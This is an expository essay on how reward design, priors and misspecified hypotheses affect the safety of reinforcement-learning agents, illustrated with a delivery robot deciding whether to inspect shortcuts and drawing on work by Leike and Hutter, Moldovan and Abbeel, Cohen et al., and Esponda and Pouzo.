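A designer can also change the agent's prior instead of its reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans Bayes-optimally with a prior over all computable environments whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, they construct a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI follows π because it expects terrible consequences if it deviates.

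Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary prior over all these environments and add a special environment. It behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows π, but after the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever. They assign this environment a share 1/(1 + ε) of the agent's belief, where ε is a small number, and leave the rest to the ordinary prior.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that departing from π leads to permanent misery. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the expected return from departing is at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. Following π is the only optimal choice as long as the agent expects a return above 0.01 from it. If the agent expects less, it may depart from π.

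Experience cannot correct this belief while the agent obeys, because the special environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions about everything that happens under π, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. The agent could test the threat only by disobeying, which it believes would be a mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to ordinary priors that are not among the environments the agent considers.

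A dogmatic prior can even enforce the budget of 0.3. The policy "play A in the first three rounds of every ten and B in the other seven" is computable and deterministic, so some prior makes it uniquely optimal. But the designer has to supply the schedule. The prior only makes the agent follow it, by leading the agent to expect a penalty if it deviates.

A rule encoded as an ordinary belief is less durable because evidence can change the belief. Suppose a designer wants the delivery robot always to inspect shortcuts, and so exaggerates the danger by giving it imaginary starting counts of one shaft and 99 clear shortcuts. If the robot inspects n shortcuts and finds them all clear, its estimate of the risk falls to 1/(100 + n). After about 4,900 inspections the estimate reaches 0.0002, and a robot that considers each delivery separately will stop inspecting. It may be right to stop, but the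 designer wanted a permanent rule. While the exaggeration lasts, it also affects every other decision that depends on the frequency of shafts, such as how much to spend on rescue equipment.

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a related result, the complete class theorem, in the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. If the number of environments is finite and some technical conditions hold, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

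In the delivery problem, the shortcut is either clear or hides a shaft. No other plan or random mixture of plans matches or beats inspecting first in both cases, and inspecting is indeed optimal for most values of p. Tossing a coin to choose between the long road and driving straight in earns an average of 0.5 if the shortcut is clear and −500 if it hides a shaft. Inspecting earns 0.8 and −0.2, which is better in both cases, so the coin toss is not optimal for any value of p.

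Wald's theorem thus supports premise 2 in the most important case. If a rule is not optimal under any prior, some other rule does better whatever the true state of the world, and a sensible designer would switch to it. But "better" here means better by the stated payoffs. Playing A only 30 percent of the time looks inadmissible if we count the reward alone, because always playing A earns more. The budget protects something the payoffs omit, and changing the probabilities can't make up for that unless the agent also becomes uncertain about the payoffs.

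Admissibility excludes no policy in Leike and Hutter's setting. They prove that when all computable environments are possible, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. This is because some conceivable environment rewards even the most foolish behaviour.

Premise 2 is therefore true in the weak sense that, for any definite way of behaving, including any cautious one, some combination of reward and prior makes it optimal. But the recipe of +1 and −1 and the dogmatic prior both start from the finished policy. A designer who can write either of them has already written the rule, so the translation saves no work. It also gives no reason to think the resulting beliefs are true, which premise 1 requires.

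### Rules about acts and rules about outcomes

To follow a rule about acts, such as "Never enter an uninspected shortcut", the robot has to recognise a shortcut and remember whether it has inspected it. To follow a rule about outcomes, such as "Never accept a risk of more than 0.001 of falling into a trap", it needs an estimate of p, the probability of a trap. If the designer has set p at one in a million when the true figure is one in a hundred, the rule about acts still keeps the robot out of uninspected shortcuts, but the rule about outcomes lets it enter them. Any error in the prior makes a limit on risk less reliable, because the agent uses the prior to calculate the risk.

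Most constraints that researchers use are of the second kind. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common types. The loosest cap the expected total cost of a run or the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Others cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest require the cost to stay under a limit at every step with probability 1. All seven restrict the events that a policy would produce, and those events depend on the environment. A limit on each step comes close to a rule about acts if the agent can tell the cost of an action from its current situation and always has a permitted action left.

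Rules about acts are also the easiest to turn into rewards. A penalty of 2 for entering an uninspected shortcut enforces the delivery robot's rule however much an inspection reduces its reward, because the reward for taking the shortcut is never more than 1 and the long road is always available. Philosophers have used the same method to fit absolute moral prohibitions into expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a theory that values saving any number of lives at no more than 100 in total and killing an innocent person at −1000. No number of lives saved can then justify a certain killing. But a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10 percent, so the prohibition is absolute only when the agent knows that the act would break it.

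A list of forbidden actions cannot separate a safe policy from an unsafe one when both use the same action in the same state. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) constructs an environment where this happens. The two policies differ in what the agent does next and how often it repeats the action. An action with a small chance of disaster may be acceptable once and fatal if repeated indefinitely, so a designer who has to label the action itself as safe or unsafe will be wrong about one of the two policies.

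### Small risks that add up

Moral philosophers ran into the problem of repetition when they asked how absolute prohibitions apply under uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. The first is that a prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of violating it, which would forbid nearly everything, since almost any act might break a forgotten promise. The second is that it applies only when the violation is certain, which would forbid almost nothing. The third is that it forbids any act whose probability of violating it is above some threshold t.

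Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against thresholds with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to prevent it is to shoot that skier. Shooting is allowed if the skier means to kill, and absolutely forbidden if the skier is unaware of the danger. Suppose the threshold t is 10 percent and each skier independently has a 6 percent chance of being unaware. The threshold then permits either shot on its own but forbids the pair, because the chance that at least one skier is unaware is 11.6 percent.

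The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges the possible reply that we should judge each shot separately. In its example, a marksman has one bullet and can hit both skiers with it. The single shot is forbidden because it has an 11.6 percent chance of killing someone who is unaware, but two separate shots with the same result would be allowed.

Small risks add up quickly across many machines. Suppose a company sends out a thousand robots and lets each accept a 0.001 risk of doing harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one robot does harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, even though every robot has kept to the rule.

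The natural fix is to apply the limit to the total. A constrained MDP does this within a run, because its budget limits the agent's total expected cost. Wachi and colleagues note that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so a budget of 0.001 expected visits also keeps the chance of any visit at or below 0.001. To keep the whole fleet within that limit, the company would have to limit each robot to about one in a million. It would also have to decide which robots and which years to count in the total, because a threshold alone doesn't specify them.

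Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed setting the limit separately for each person at risk. Whether we may shoot one skier then does not depend on what we do to the other. Huemer objects that this rule permits exposing many people to a risk just under the threshold but forbids exposing one person to a risk just over it. With a limit of 0.001, a robot may impose a risk of 0.0009 on each of a thousand people, for 0.9 expected victims in total, but may not impose a risk of 0.0011 on one person. The original problem also returns when the same person faces many small risks.

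Thresholds also seem arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive one from a principle that almost everyone accepts, which is that we shouldn't choose an option if another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. He considers someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a match. If keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any boredom, then helping dominates going to the match once the probability of having promised is at least 50 percent. This explains why there should be a threshold, but 50 percent is too high to be useful as a limit on the risk of killing someone. Tarsney also calls his own answer to the problem of combined acts intuitively imperfect.

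A planner that assigns a numerical loss to each harm avoids the inconsistency. If each harm counts as a loss of 1000, an act with a 0.001 risk of harm has an expected loss of 1. A thousand such acts have an expected loss of 1000, whether we assess them one by one or all together. This consistency doesn't make the fleet safer. If each act has a gain of 1.5, the planner approves all thousand, even though the chance of at least one harm is 63 percent. A company that finds this unacceptable has to raise the loss per harm above 1500, or add a penalty for the first harm anywhere in the fleet if that is what it wants to avoid.

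Rules about acts largely escape the dilemma, because an agent can often be sure whether it is obeying them. Huemer discusses a similar proposal in ethics, which limits the absolute prohibition to intended harm on the grounds that people know their own intentions. He reports Jackson and Smith's objection that people may be wrong about their intentions too. A robot's record of its inspections is more reliable than introspection, but a robot that mistakes a shortcut for an ordinary road will break its rule without knowing it.

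### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel propose requiring an agent to stay able to return to where it started, a rule that appears to need no list of dangers. Their example is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and should be able to land safely whenever its operators end the experiment. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent following it, when recalled at an unknown moment, can return to its starting point with probability at least δ.

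The agent has to calculate this probability from its beliefs about the environment, so the rule is about outcomes and depends on the prior. If the bridge holds a loaded robot in every environment in the prior, the robot will cross it, confident that it can come back.

How the agent uses its beliefs also matters. Suppose a robot can return home by only one of two paths, each equally likely to be the right one, and the wrong path is fatal. A way home exists, but the robot doesn't know which path it is, so Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return plan that works with probability δ across all the possible environments taken together. They also show that planning for the average environment can make an unsafe policy look safe. If a gate is equally likely to be always open or always locked, the gate in the average environment opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that plans to keep trying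 will wrongly conclude that it is sure to get through.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. They tested it on simulated terrain where a robot could get stuck. In one case, a move would cut off the way back if an unseen square had one particular height out of five, so the true chance of being able to return was 80 percent. The robot did not make the move with δ at 1. It made the move only with δ at 0.6 or below, because the stricter condition overestimated the danger by a factor of two. In other tests, a robot using the safety condition saw the whole map, while one without it got stuck first.

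The rule "you should always be able to return to the start state" is easy to say but hard to write as a reward. Skalse and Abate use it as an example of a task that concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does. They prove that for any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the task would, but no single reward does so in all environments. To write the reward for a particular environment, a designer would have to work out which states allow a return to the start, something the agent was supposed to discover for itself.

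Ray and colleagues object that the rule forbids good irreversible acts along with bad ones. It would stop a robot from cooking a meal or surgically removing a tumour, because neither act can be undone. The rule can also permit harm that does not hinder the robot's return. For example, if the model of the environment leaves out bystanders, knocking one over counts as reversible.

A designer can restrict the rule to exploration, when the agent has most to learn and little reason to do anything final, or add exceptions for approved acts, but each exception adds to the hand-written specification. A planner needs no exceptions, because it compares what an irreversible act achieves with the value of the options the act removes. For the surgical robot, this comparison requires a reward that distinguishes a tumour from a healthy organ, and a reasonable estimate of the probability that the tissue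 is a tumour.

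## When the prior gives the true environment too little weight

A planner needs probabilities to weigh an irreversible act against its benefits. Premise 3 is that these probabilities can be moderately wrong without doing much harm. We start with the case where the true environment is in the prior but has the wrong probability.

### How much a wrong prior can lose

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If P puts the chance of a shaft at 0.3 and Q puts it at 0.1, and nothing else is uncertain, the distance is 0.2.

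Suppose environments come from P but the agent plans with Q. Let V_P(π) be the expected return of policy π when environments come from P, and let R be the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns. Changing P into Q moves a share TV(P, Q) of the probability from some environments to others, which can change an average return by at most R·TV(P, Q). If π_P and π_Q are the optimal policies for P and Q, then

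V_P(π_P) ≤ V_Q(π_P) + R·TV(P, Q) ≤ V_Q(π_Q) + R·TV(P, Q)

V_Q(π_Q) ≤ V_P(π_Q) + R·TV(P, Q).

The second step in the first line holds because π_Q is the best policy under Q. Together, the two lines show that the agent loses at most 2R·TV(P, Q) by planning with the wrong prior.

In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) prove a bound of the same form for designers who estimate the prior from a sample of training environments. Their results also indicate how large the sample may have to be. Halving the guaranteed error takes at least eight times as many training environments if the environments differ in a single number, such as the position of a goal on a semicircle, and at least four thousand times as many if they differ in ten numbers.

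For posterior sampling, the bound is weaker by a factor of H, the number of steps the agent takes. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) prove that a sampler with the wrong prior earns at most 2H²·TV(P, Q)·B less than a sampler with the right one, when the average rewards of the best and worst actions differ by at most B. The corresponding bound for an optimal planner is 2H·TV(P, Q)·B, because the agent's choices can change its return by up to BH.

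The extra H appears because a sampler is not optimal for either prior, so the proof can no longer use the step that relied on π_Q being optimal. Simchowitz and colleagues instead bound the probability that the two samplers behave differently. At each step, they choose different actions with probability at most 2·TV(P, Q) on average. Over H steps, the probability that their runs differ at all is therefore at most 2H·TV(P, Q), and a difference can change the return by up to BH.

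They also construct a problem in which the loss does grow with H². One of many actions gives a reward of almost 1 per step and the others give almost none, and the agent does not know which action is the good one. A further action has a small probability ε of giving a reward of 1. Otherwise its reward is very small, but the exact amount identifies the best action. A sampler with the right prior tries this further action with probability ε at each step, because that is the probability that it is the best one, and earns almost 1 per step after that. A sampler whose prior rules out a reward of 1 for this action never tries it. The two priors differ by only ε, but the second sampler earns about εH²/2 less. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the difference is about 5, whereas an optimal planner could lose at most 0.2 from an error of size ε in its prior.

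An optimal planner with the same wrong prior would do well in this problem, because it would try the further action first to find out which action is best. The sampler's loss comes as much from never acting just to gain information as from its prior. A simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues shows the same weakness. It had 20 actions and 16 possible tasks, and four of the actions revealed the task but never gave much reward. Samplers never tried those four, even with the right prior, whereas an algorithm that looked one step ahead started with one of them even when its prior was wrong.

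### A small distance and a large loss

Simchowitz and colleagues call the decline in performance graceful because a small error in the prior causes a proportionally small loss. But the loss can also grow in proportion to the range of returns, and a trap makes that range very wide.

Suppose that one shortcut in a hundred hides a shaft, so the true p is 0.01, but the delivery robot believes that p is 0.0001. The total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.0099. The robot's belief is below the inspection threshold of 0.0002, so it drives in without looking, for an expected return of −9.01, compared with 0.79 if it had inspected. The error loses 9.8 on a delivery that can earn at most 1. The bound of 2R·TV(P, Q) is 19.8, only about twice the actual loss.

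| True p | Believed p | Distance | What the robot does | Expected loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | Drives in | 9.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | Inspects | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 | Inspects | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.89 | Takes the long road | 0.79 |

The first two errors are the same distance from the truth, but one causes a loss 98 times as large as the other. The third is much further from the truth but causes no loss, because inspecting is the right choice at both probabilities. The harm depends on whether the error changes the robot's decision and on how much the new decision can lose. A robot that overestimates the danger will at worst take the long road and give up a return of less than 1, while one that underestimates it may lose 1000. A designer who is unsure of p should therefore err on the high side, at least when the agent has a safe alternative.

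Higher stakes also make a planner more careful. If a fall meant a loss of a million instead of a thousand, the robot would inspect whenever it put p above 0.0000002. It would then drive in only if it underestimated the true p by a factor of 50,000, compared with 50 for the original loss. Designers can still make errors that large, for example by using accident records from a region with hardly any shafts. Such an error would barely increase the distance between the distributions, but the expected loss would be about 10,000 per delivery.

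In this example, a posterior sampler loses only about 0.09 from having the wrong prior, because it nearly always drives in even with the right one. A bound on this loss therefore doesn't make an agent safe if it is already unsafe with the right prior.

### Errors that experience corrects

Over many deliveries, data can correct a wrong prior if the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment a positive probability, however small. This is hard to ensure when the environment contains other agents that also learn and plan, because each agent's prior must include agents that reason about priors like its own. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves the problem in theory with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that a program can consult to predict its own behaviour.

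Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, show how quickly the effect of a wrong prior on predictions fades. They measure prediction error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened. If the wrong prior Q and the right prior P rule out the same possibilities, then using Q adds at most KL(P‖Q)/T to the average loss over T observations, so the added loss approaches zero as T grows. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P/Q) over environments drawn from P. In one of their examples, a learner starts with the wrong average for the coefficients of a linear model, and the data eventually correct it. But a learner that starts out certain that a coefficient is zero may never recover if the true value is not zero.

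For the delivery robot, the divergence is

0.01·ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99·ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036.

This is the most the wrong prior can add to the expected total log loss, however many observations the robot makes. It is about a twentieth of the log loss from predicting one toss of a fair coin. But the same error loses 9.8 on the first delivery. So a prior can be almost perfect by a standard measure of prediction and still lead to a ruinous decision. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026) make the related point in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* that a model can fit the data well and still rank two neighbouring actions in the wrong order.

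Shufaro and colleagues also calculate how long a confident error can last. In their example, an algorithm chooses among eight doses of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil over successive treatment cycles. Its prior assigns 80 percent probability to a dose that is wrong for this patient, and the right dose is one of seven that share the other 20 percent. A wrong dose lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. If the algorithm favours the doses it considers most likely to be best, it may have to give a wrong dose at least 30 times before it can identify the right one with 99 percent confidence, but the course of treatment has only 12 cycles.

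This minimum grows slowly as the prior becomes more confident. By their formula, a prior that puts 99.9 percent probability on the wrong dose raises it from 30 to about 47. An imperfect prior can still be much better than none. In their simulations, a learner without prior knowledge had 1.85 times as much regret as one that started from a simplified model of the drug. The learner with the model had lower regret at every calibration error they tested.

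Correction can take much longer if an agent prefers actions that give it no evidence of its error. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study a posterior sampler with two actions and two possible environments. In their hardest case, action 2 gives a reward half the time in both environments, while action 1 gives a reward slightly more often than action 2 in the true environment and slightly less often in the other. If the sampler assigns the true environment probability w, it tries action 1 with probability w and otherwise plays action 2, which leaves its belief unchanged. When w is one in ten thousand, it takes ten thousand rounds on average to try the better action for the first time. Liu and Li prove that regret over T rounds can be proportional to √(T/w), so making w a hundred times smaller can make the regret ten times larger.

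A grain of truth therefore helps agents most when they have plenty of time. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that recommends articles to a new visitor, who may leave before the site has made enough recommendations to correct a bad prior.

The agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has followed the worst possible policy so far can still obtain most of the value by switching to the best one. Without a condition like this, regret can grow in proportion to time, because a trapped agent keeps earning less reward than the best policy would have.

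Suppose the delivery robot encounters a new shortcut every day and judges each delivery on its own. One shortcut in a hundred hides a shaft, but the robot gives this rate a probability of only 0.001 and gives the remaining 0.999 to a rate of one in ten thousand. It estimates the risk at about 0.00011, so it drives in without inspecting. If it falls early on and a tow truck can pull it out, the fall multiplies the odds in favour of the true rate by 100. The robot's estimate of the risk rises to about 0.001, and it starts to inspect. It has lost 1000 once, but what it learned improves its later deliveries.

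### Errors that experience leaves in place

If nobody can pull the robot out, it cannot use what it learns from the fall to improve later deliveries. Its earlier trips also mislead it. A clear shortcut is slightly more probable if shafts are rare, so every trip the robot survives lowers its estimate of the danger. After 100 clear trips, the probability it gives to the true environment has dropped from 0.001 to about 0.0004. To learn that a trap is common, an agent needs evidence other than its own survival, such as an inspection or the news that another robot failed to return.

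An exaggerated fear can also persist. Suppose that inspecting is harmless, but the robot believes with probability s that inspecting any shortcut will set off a fatal landslide. With p at 0.01, it expects an inspection to be worth about 0.79 − 1001s, so it takes the long road if s is above about 0.0008. It learns nothing there about whether inspections are dangerous, so its belief doesn't change and it gives up 0.79 on every delivery.

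A robot that planned for 100 deliveries would accept more risk, because surviving one inspection would prove that the others were safe too. But if s were above about 7 percent, it would still refuse to inspect, and so would never discover that its belief was false.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is an extreme case of such a belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never come to act optimally with a bad prior, and that adding exploration, such as posterior sampling, can alleviate this. Posterior sampling helps because the agent sometimes acts as if an environment it considers unlikely were the true one. The robot would occasionally act as if inspections were safe and the shortcut clear, but it would then drive straight into the shortcut.

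### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that the danger of adding exploration is general. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future return eventually approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. Even an agent at the bottom of a shaft meets this requirement, because no policy could do better from there, but the exploration needed to meet it can lead the agent into the shaft.

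The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to receive nearly the highest possible reward for ever. Suppose the agent keeps coming across a ledge, and has jumped off nine times and then stopped. Some environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the highest possible reward for ever after the tenth jump. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to jump again. The same argument applies after each further jump. If the opportunity for a behaviour keeps recurring, and a computer program could describe that behaviour, the agent therefore repeats it without limit.

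If each jump has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 jumps is at most about 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is at most about one in 22,000. Over unlimited time, an agent of this kind is certain either to be destroyed or to permanently lose every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They point out that even a pen gives a person some capacity for self-destruction.

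A slightly weaker result holds for agents that approach the best achievable return only on average over time, including the version of posterior sampling that researchers have proved works in general environments. The theorem rules out any guarantee of both eventual optimality in every environment and lasting safety in an environment where destruction remains possible. It does not show that a cautious explorer would be destroyed within any particular period.

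Much reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues consider this simplification particularly risky. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of random noise often does only slightly worse than expected, but one designed for a world without traps may fail completely in a world that has them. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he had to accept that he might be missing something wonderful.

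A Bayes-optimal agent can make the same choice, because it explores only when it expects to gain by it. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two actions at each step. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on, though the agent gives a 50 percent probability to its never paying. A reward one step later is worth 0.9 as much. The agent gives a 25 percent probability to the second action paying from the start, and on a scale where always receiving 1 is worth 1, trying it at once and then reverting to the first action if it fails is worth

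0.25·1 + 0.75·0.9·0.5 = 0.5875.

Always playing the first action is worth 0.5, so exploring is worthwhile at the beginning. Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and receives nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability that the action never pays to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent is better off not trying again. If the second action starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will never find out and will keep receiving half of what it could. The same reasoning could keep the agent alive in a world with ledges it could fall from.

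Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worthwhile. In an online discussion of their paper, a reader asked why they did not recommend Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. One author replied that how much a Bayes-optimal agent explores and learns depends entirely on its prior. Such an agent balances learning against safety better than one that must try everything, but it is not guaranteed to find the right balance. The author preferred to leave exploration to a trusted person or system.

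This reply is an argument against any guarantee that holds for all priors, but Shah's claim was only about an agent with the right uncertainty. However, an agent with a wrong prior cannot always discover the error without taking the risk it has misjudged.

Another reader thought the theorem's requirements were too demanding, since a real agent can be confident that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. The author largely agreed about physics, but argued that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A third commenter maintained that some exploration is safe in practice. People try unfamiliar foods without knowing whether they will like them, because they are confident the food will not poison them. An agent can explore in the same way if its prior is right about which experiments are harmless. But an agent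 can also be confident when its prior is wrong, as the robot that puts p at 0.0001 is when it drives into the shortcut.

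## When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

The bounds for a prior with the wrong weights offer no protection if the prior excludes the true environment. The total variation distance between the prior and the truth is then 1, so the bound 2R·TV(P, Q) allows any loss possible in the problem. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that more data generally cannot fix a model that excludes the truth, and that even some very complex models may exclude it.

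### Convergence to the closest wrong hypothesis

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk analyzed the case where observations are independent draws from a distribution that no hypothesis matches. He showed that, under suitable technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the true distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch why this happens with two hypotheses whose divergences from the truth are K₁ and K₂. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 by the ratio of the probability hypothesis 1 gave it to the probability hypothesis 2 gave it. The logarithm of that ratio averages K₂ − K₁, so t observations multiply the odds by roughly exp(t(K₂ − K₁)). With enough observations, even a small difference in divergence puts nearly all the probability on the hypothesis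 that fits better.

The closest hypothesis can still be the wrong one to act on. Suppose the delivery robot reads survey reports about shortcuts elsewhere, so its own actions do not affect what it observes. Half of the shortcuts contain a parked cart, which is harmless, and one in a hundred hides a shaft. The robot considers only two hypotheses:

- The low-risk hypothesis has the right rate for carts but puts shafts at one in ten thousand.
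- The high-risk hypothesis has the right rate for shafts but puts carts at 30 percent.

The divergence is about 0.036 for the low-risk hypothesis and 0.087 for the high-risk one. After a thousand reports, the odds have typically shifted towards the low-risk hypothesis by a factor of about e⁵¹. The robot is practically certain that it should drive in without looking, for an expected return of −9.01. Carts count for more in the predictions than shafts do because they are common, but they don't affect the decision.

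The outcome also depends on details that should not matter. If the low-risk hypothesis gave shafts a probability of one in a billion, its divergence would rise to 0.151, and the robot would settle on the high-risk hypothesis and inspect. More generally, Jewson explains that the penalty for an event grows without limit as the probability a hypothesis gave it approaches zero, so a few surprising observations can change the conclusion. Statisticians have developed updating rules that limit the influence of outliers, but here those rules would limit the influence of the shaft reports, because they are the outliers.

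### A bridge that wears out

Suppose the robot has to cross a bridge on every delivery. It considers two hypotheses equally likely: the bridge never fails, or it fails with probability 1 percent at each crossing. In fact the bridge wears out, and it will collapse at crossing 200.

Before the first crossing, the robot estimates the risk at 0.5 percent. As with the uninspected shortcuts, every safe trip lowers its estimate. After 199 crossings, the probability of "never fails" is 1/(1 + 0.99¹⁹⁹), or 88 percent, and the estimated risk has fallen to 0.12 percent. The next crossing destroys the bridge, even though the robot's estimate of the risk is lower than it was before any earlier crossing.

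Suppose a fall means a loss of 100, and the robot can clip itself to a safety line that prevents the loss but reduces its return by 0.2. If it judges each crossing separately, it uses the line only while it estimates the risk of a fall to be above 0.2 percent. It therefore stops using the line after 138 safe crossings, then crosses 61 times without it before the bridge collapses.

Berk's theorem does not strictly apply, because a bridge that wears out does not produce independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the mechanism is the same. The hypothesis "never fails" predicts the first 199 crossings perfectly, and no hypothesis in the robot's prior links the danger of the next crossing to the number of crossings before it.

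A rough version of the missing hypothesis would have been enough. Suppose the robot had given a 10 percent probability to the bridge wearing out between crossings 151 and 250, and split the rest evenly between its other two hypotheses. It would have put the line back on at crossing 151 and estimated the risk at crossing 200 to be 0.29 percent.

### When the agent's actions determine its data

The robot would have crossed the bridge whatever it believed, but in many problems the agent's beliefs affect its actions, which in turn affect the data it learns from. Esponda and Pouzo call a resting point of this loop a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The agent's actions are optimal given its belief, and the belief puts all its probability on the hypotheses θ that minimise

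K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) · E[ ln( Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ) ].

Here σ(x) is the share of the time the agent takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability that x leads to consequence y, and Q_θ(y | x) is that probability under θ. E is the expectation over the true consequences. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so the data don't restrict the agent's beliefs about it.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the concept to problems where actions also change the state, and *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) extends it to agents that do more than maximise their immediate payoff.

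One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so a better one usually follows a poor one, whatever the instructor does. The instructor considers only hypotheses in which praise or criticism causes every change. If the instructor praises above-average performances and criticises the others, the best-fitting hypothesis is that criticism raises the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by the same amount. The instructor then starts to criticise some good performances as well, and seeing more students does not correct the error.

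A wrong set of hypotheses can also be harmless. In another example, a worker faces a progressive income tax but believes the tax rises linearly with income. The best-fitting line has the correct average slope around the worker's income. Only that slope affects how much work is best, so the worker still chooses the best level of effort. However, a worker who mistakes the average tax rate for the marginal one works too much.

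Some agents never settle on one action. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a firm that can charge a price of 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so its average revenue is 68 or 20. The firm believes that sales follow a line a − bx, where x is the price, a is between 33 and 40, and b is between 3 and 3.5. The true line is 42 − 4x, so the true values of a and b are both outside the ranges the firm considers.

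If the firm always charges 2, its best-fitting hypothesis is 40 − 3x, which predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, every hypothesis that fits its sales predicts more revenue at a price of 2, so it lowers the price again. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 on average once every 36 periods and loses 48 in revenue each time.

Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a firm with a wrong model of demand can switch back and forth between prices forever. Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack later analysed agents with two hypotheses and found that a patient agent's beliefs may fail to converge in cases where a short-sighted agent's would. An agent that values information for its future use may therefore still keep cycling. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto showed that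 the share of time spent on each action still converges in some of these examples, but they also found cases where even the shares keep changing.

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify what can happen to a posterior sampler with two actions and two hypotheses in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*. They apply their results to a firm that is wrong about how strongly price affects sales and unsure about the overall level of demand. The table gives invented figures for two such firms. Each firm charges 6 when it samples the high-demand hypothesis and 4 when it samples the low-demand one.

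| Firm's view of price sensitivity | Price | Sales predicted by high-demand hypothesis | Sales predicted by low-demand hypothesis | Actual average sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Too low | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Too high | 6 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Too high | 4 | 16 | 8 | 11 |

The firm that underestimates price sensitivity finds evidence against whichever hypothesis it acts on. At a price of 6, actual sales are closer to the low-demand prediction, and at a price of 4 they are closer to the high-demand one, so its beliefs swing back and forth forever. With these figures, it charges each price half the time, even though the low price brings in 28 per period and the high price only 18.

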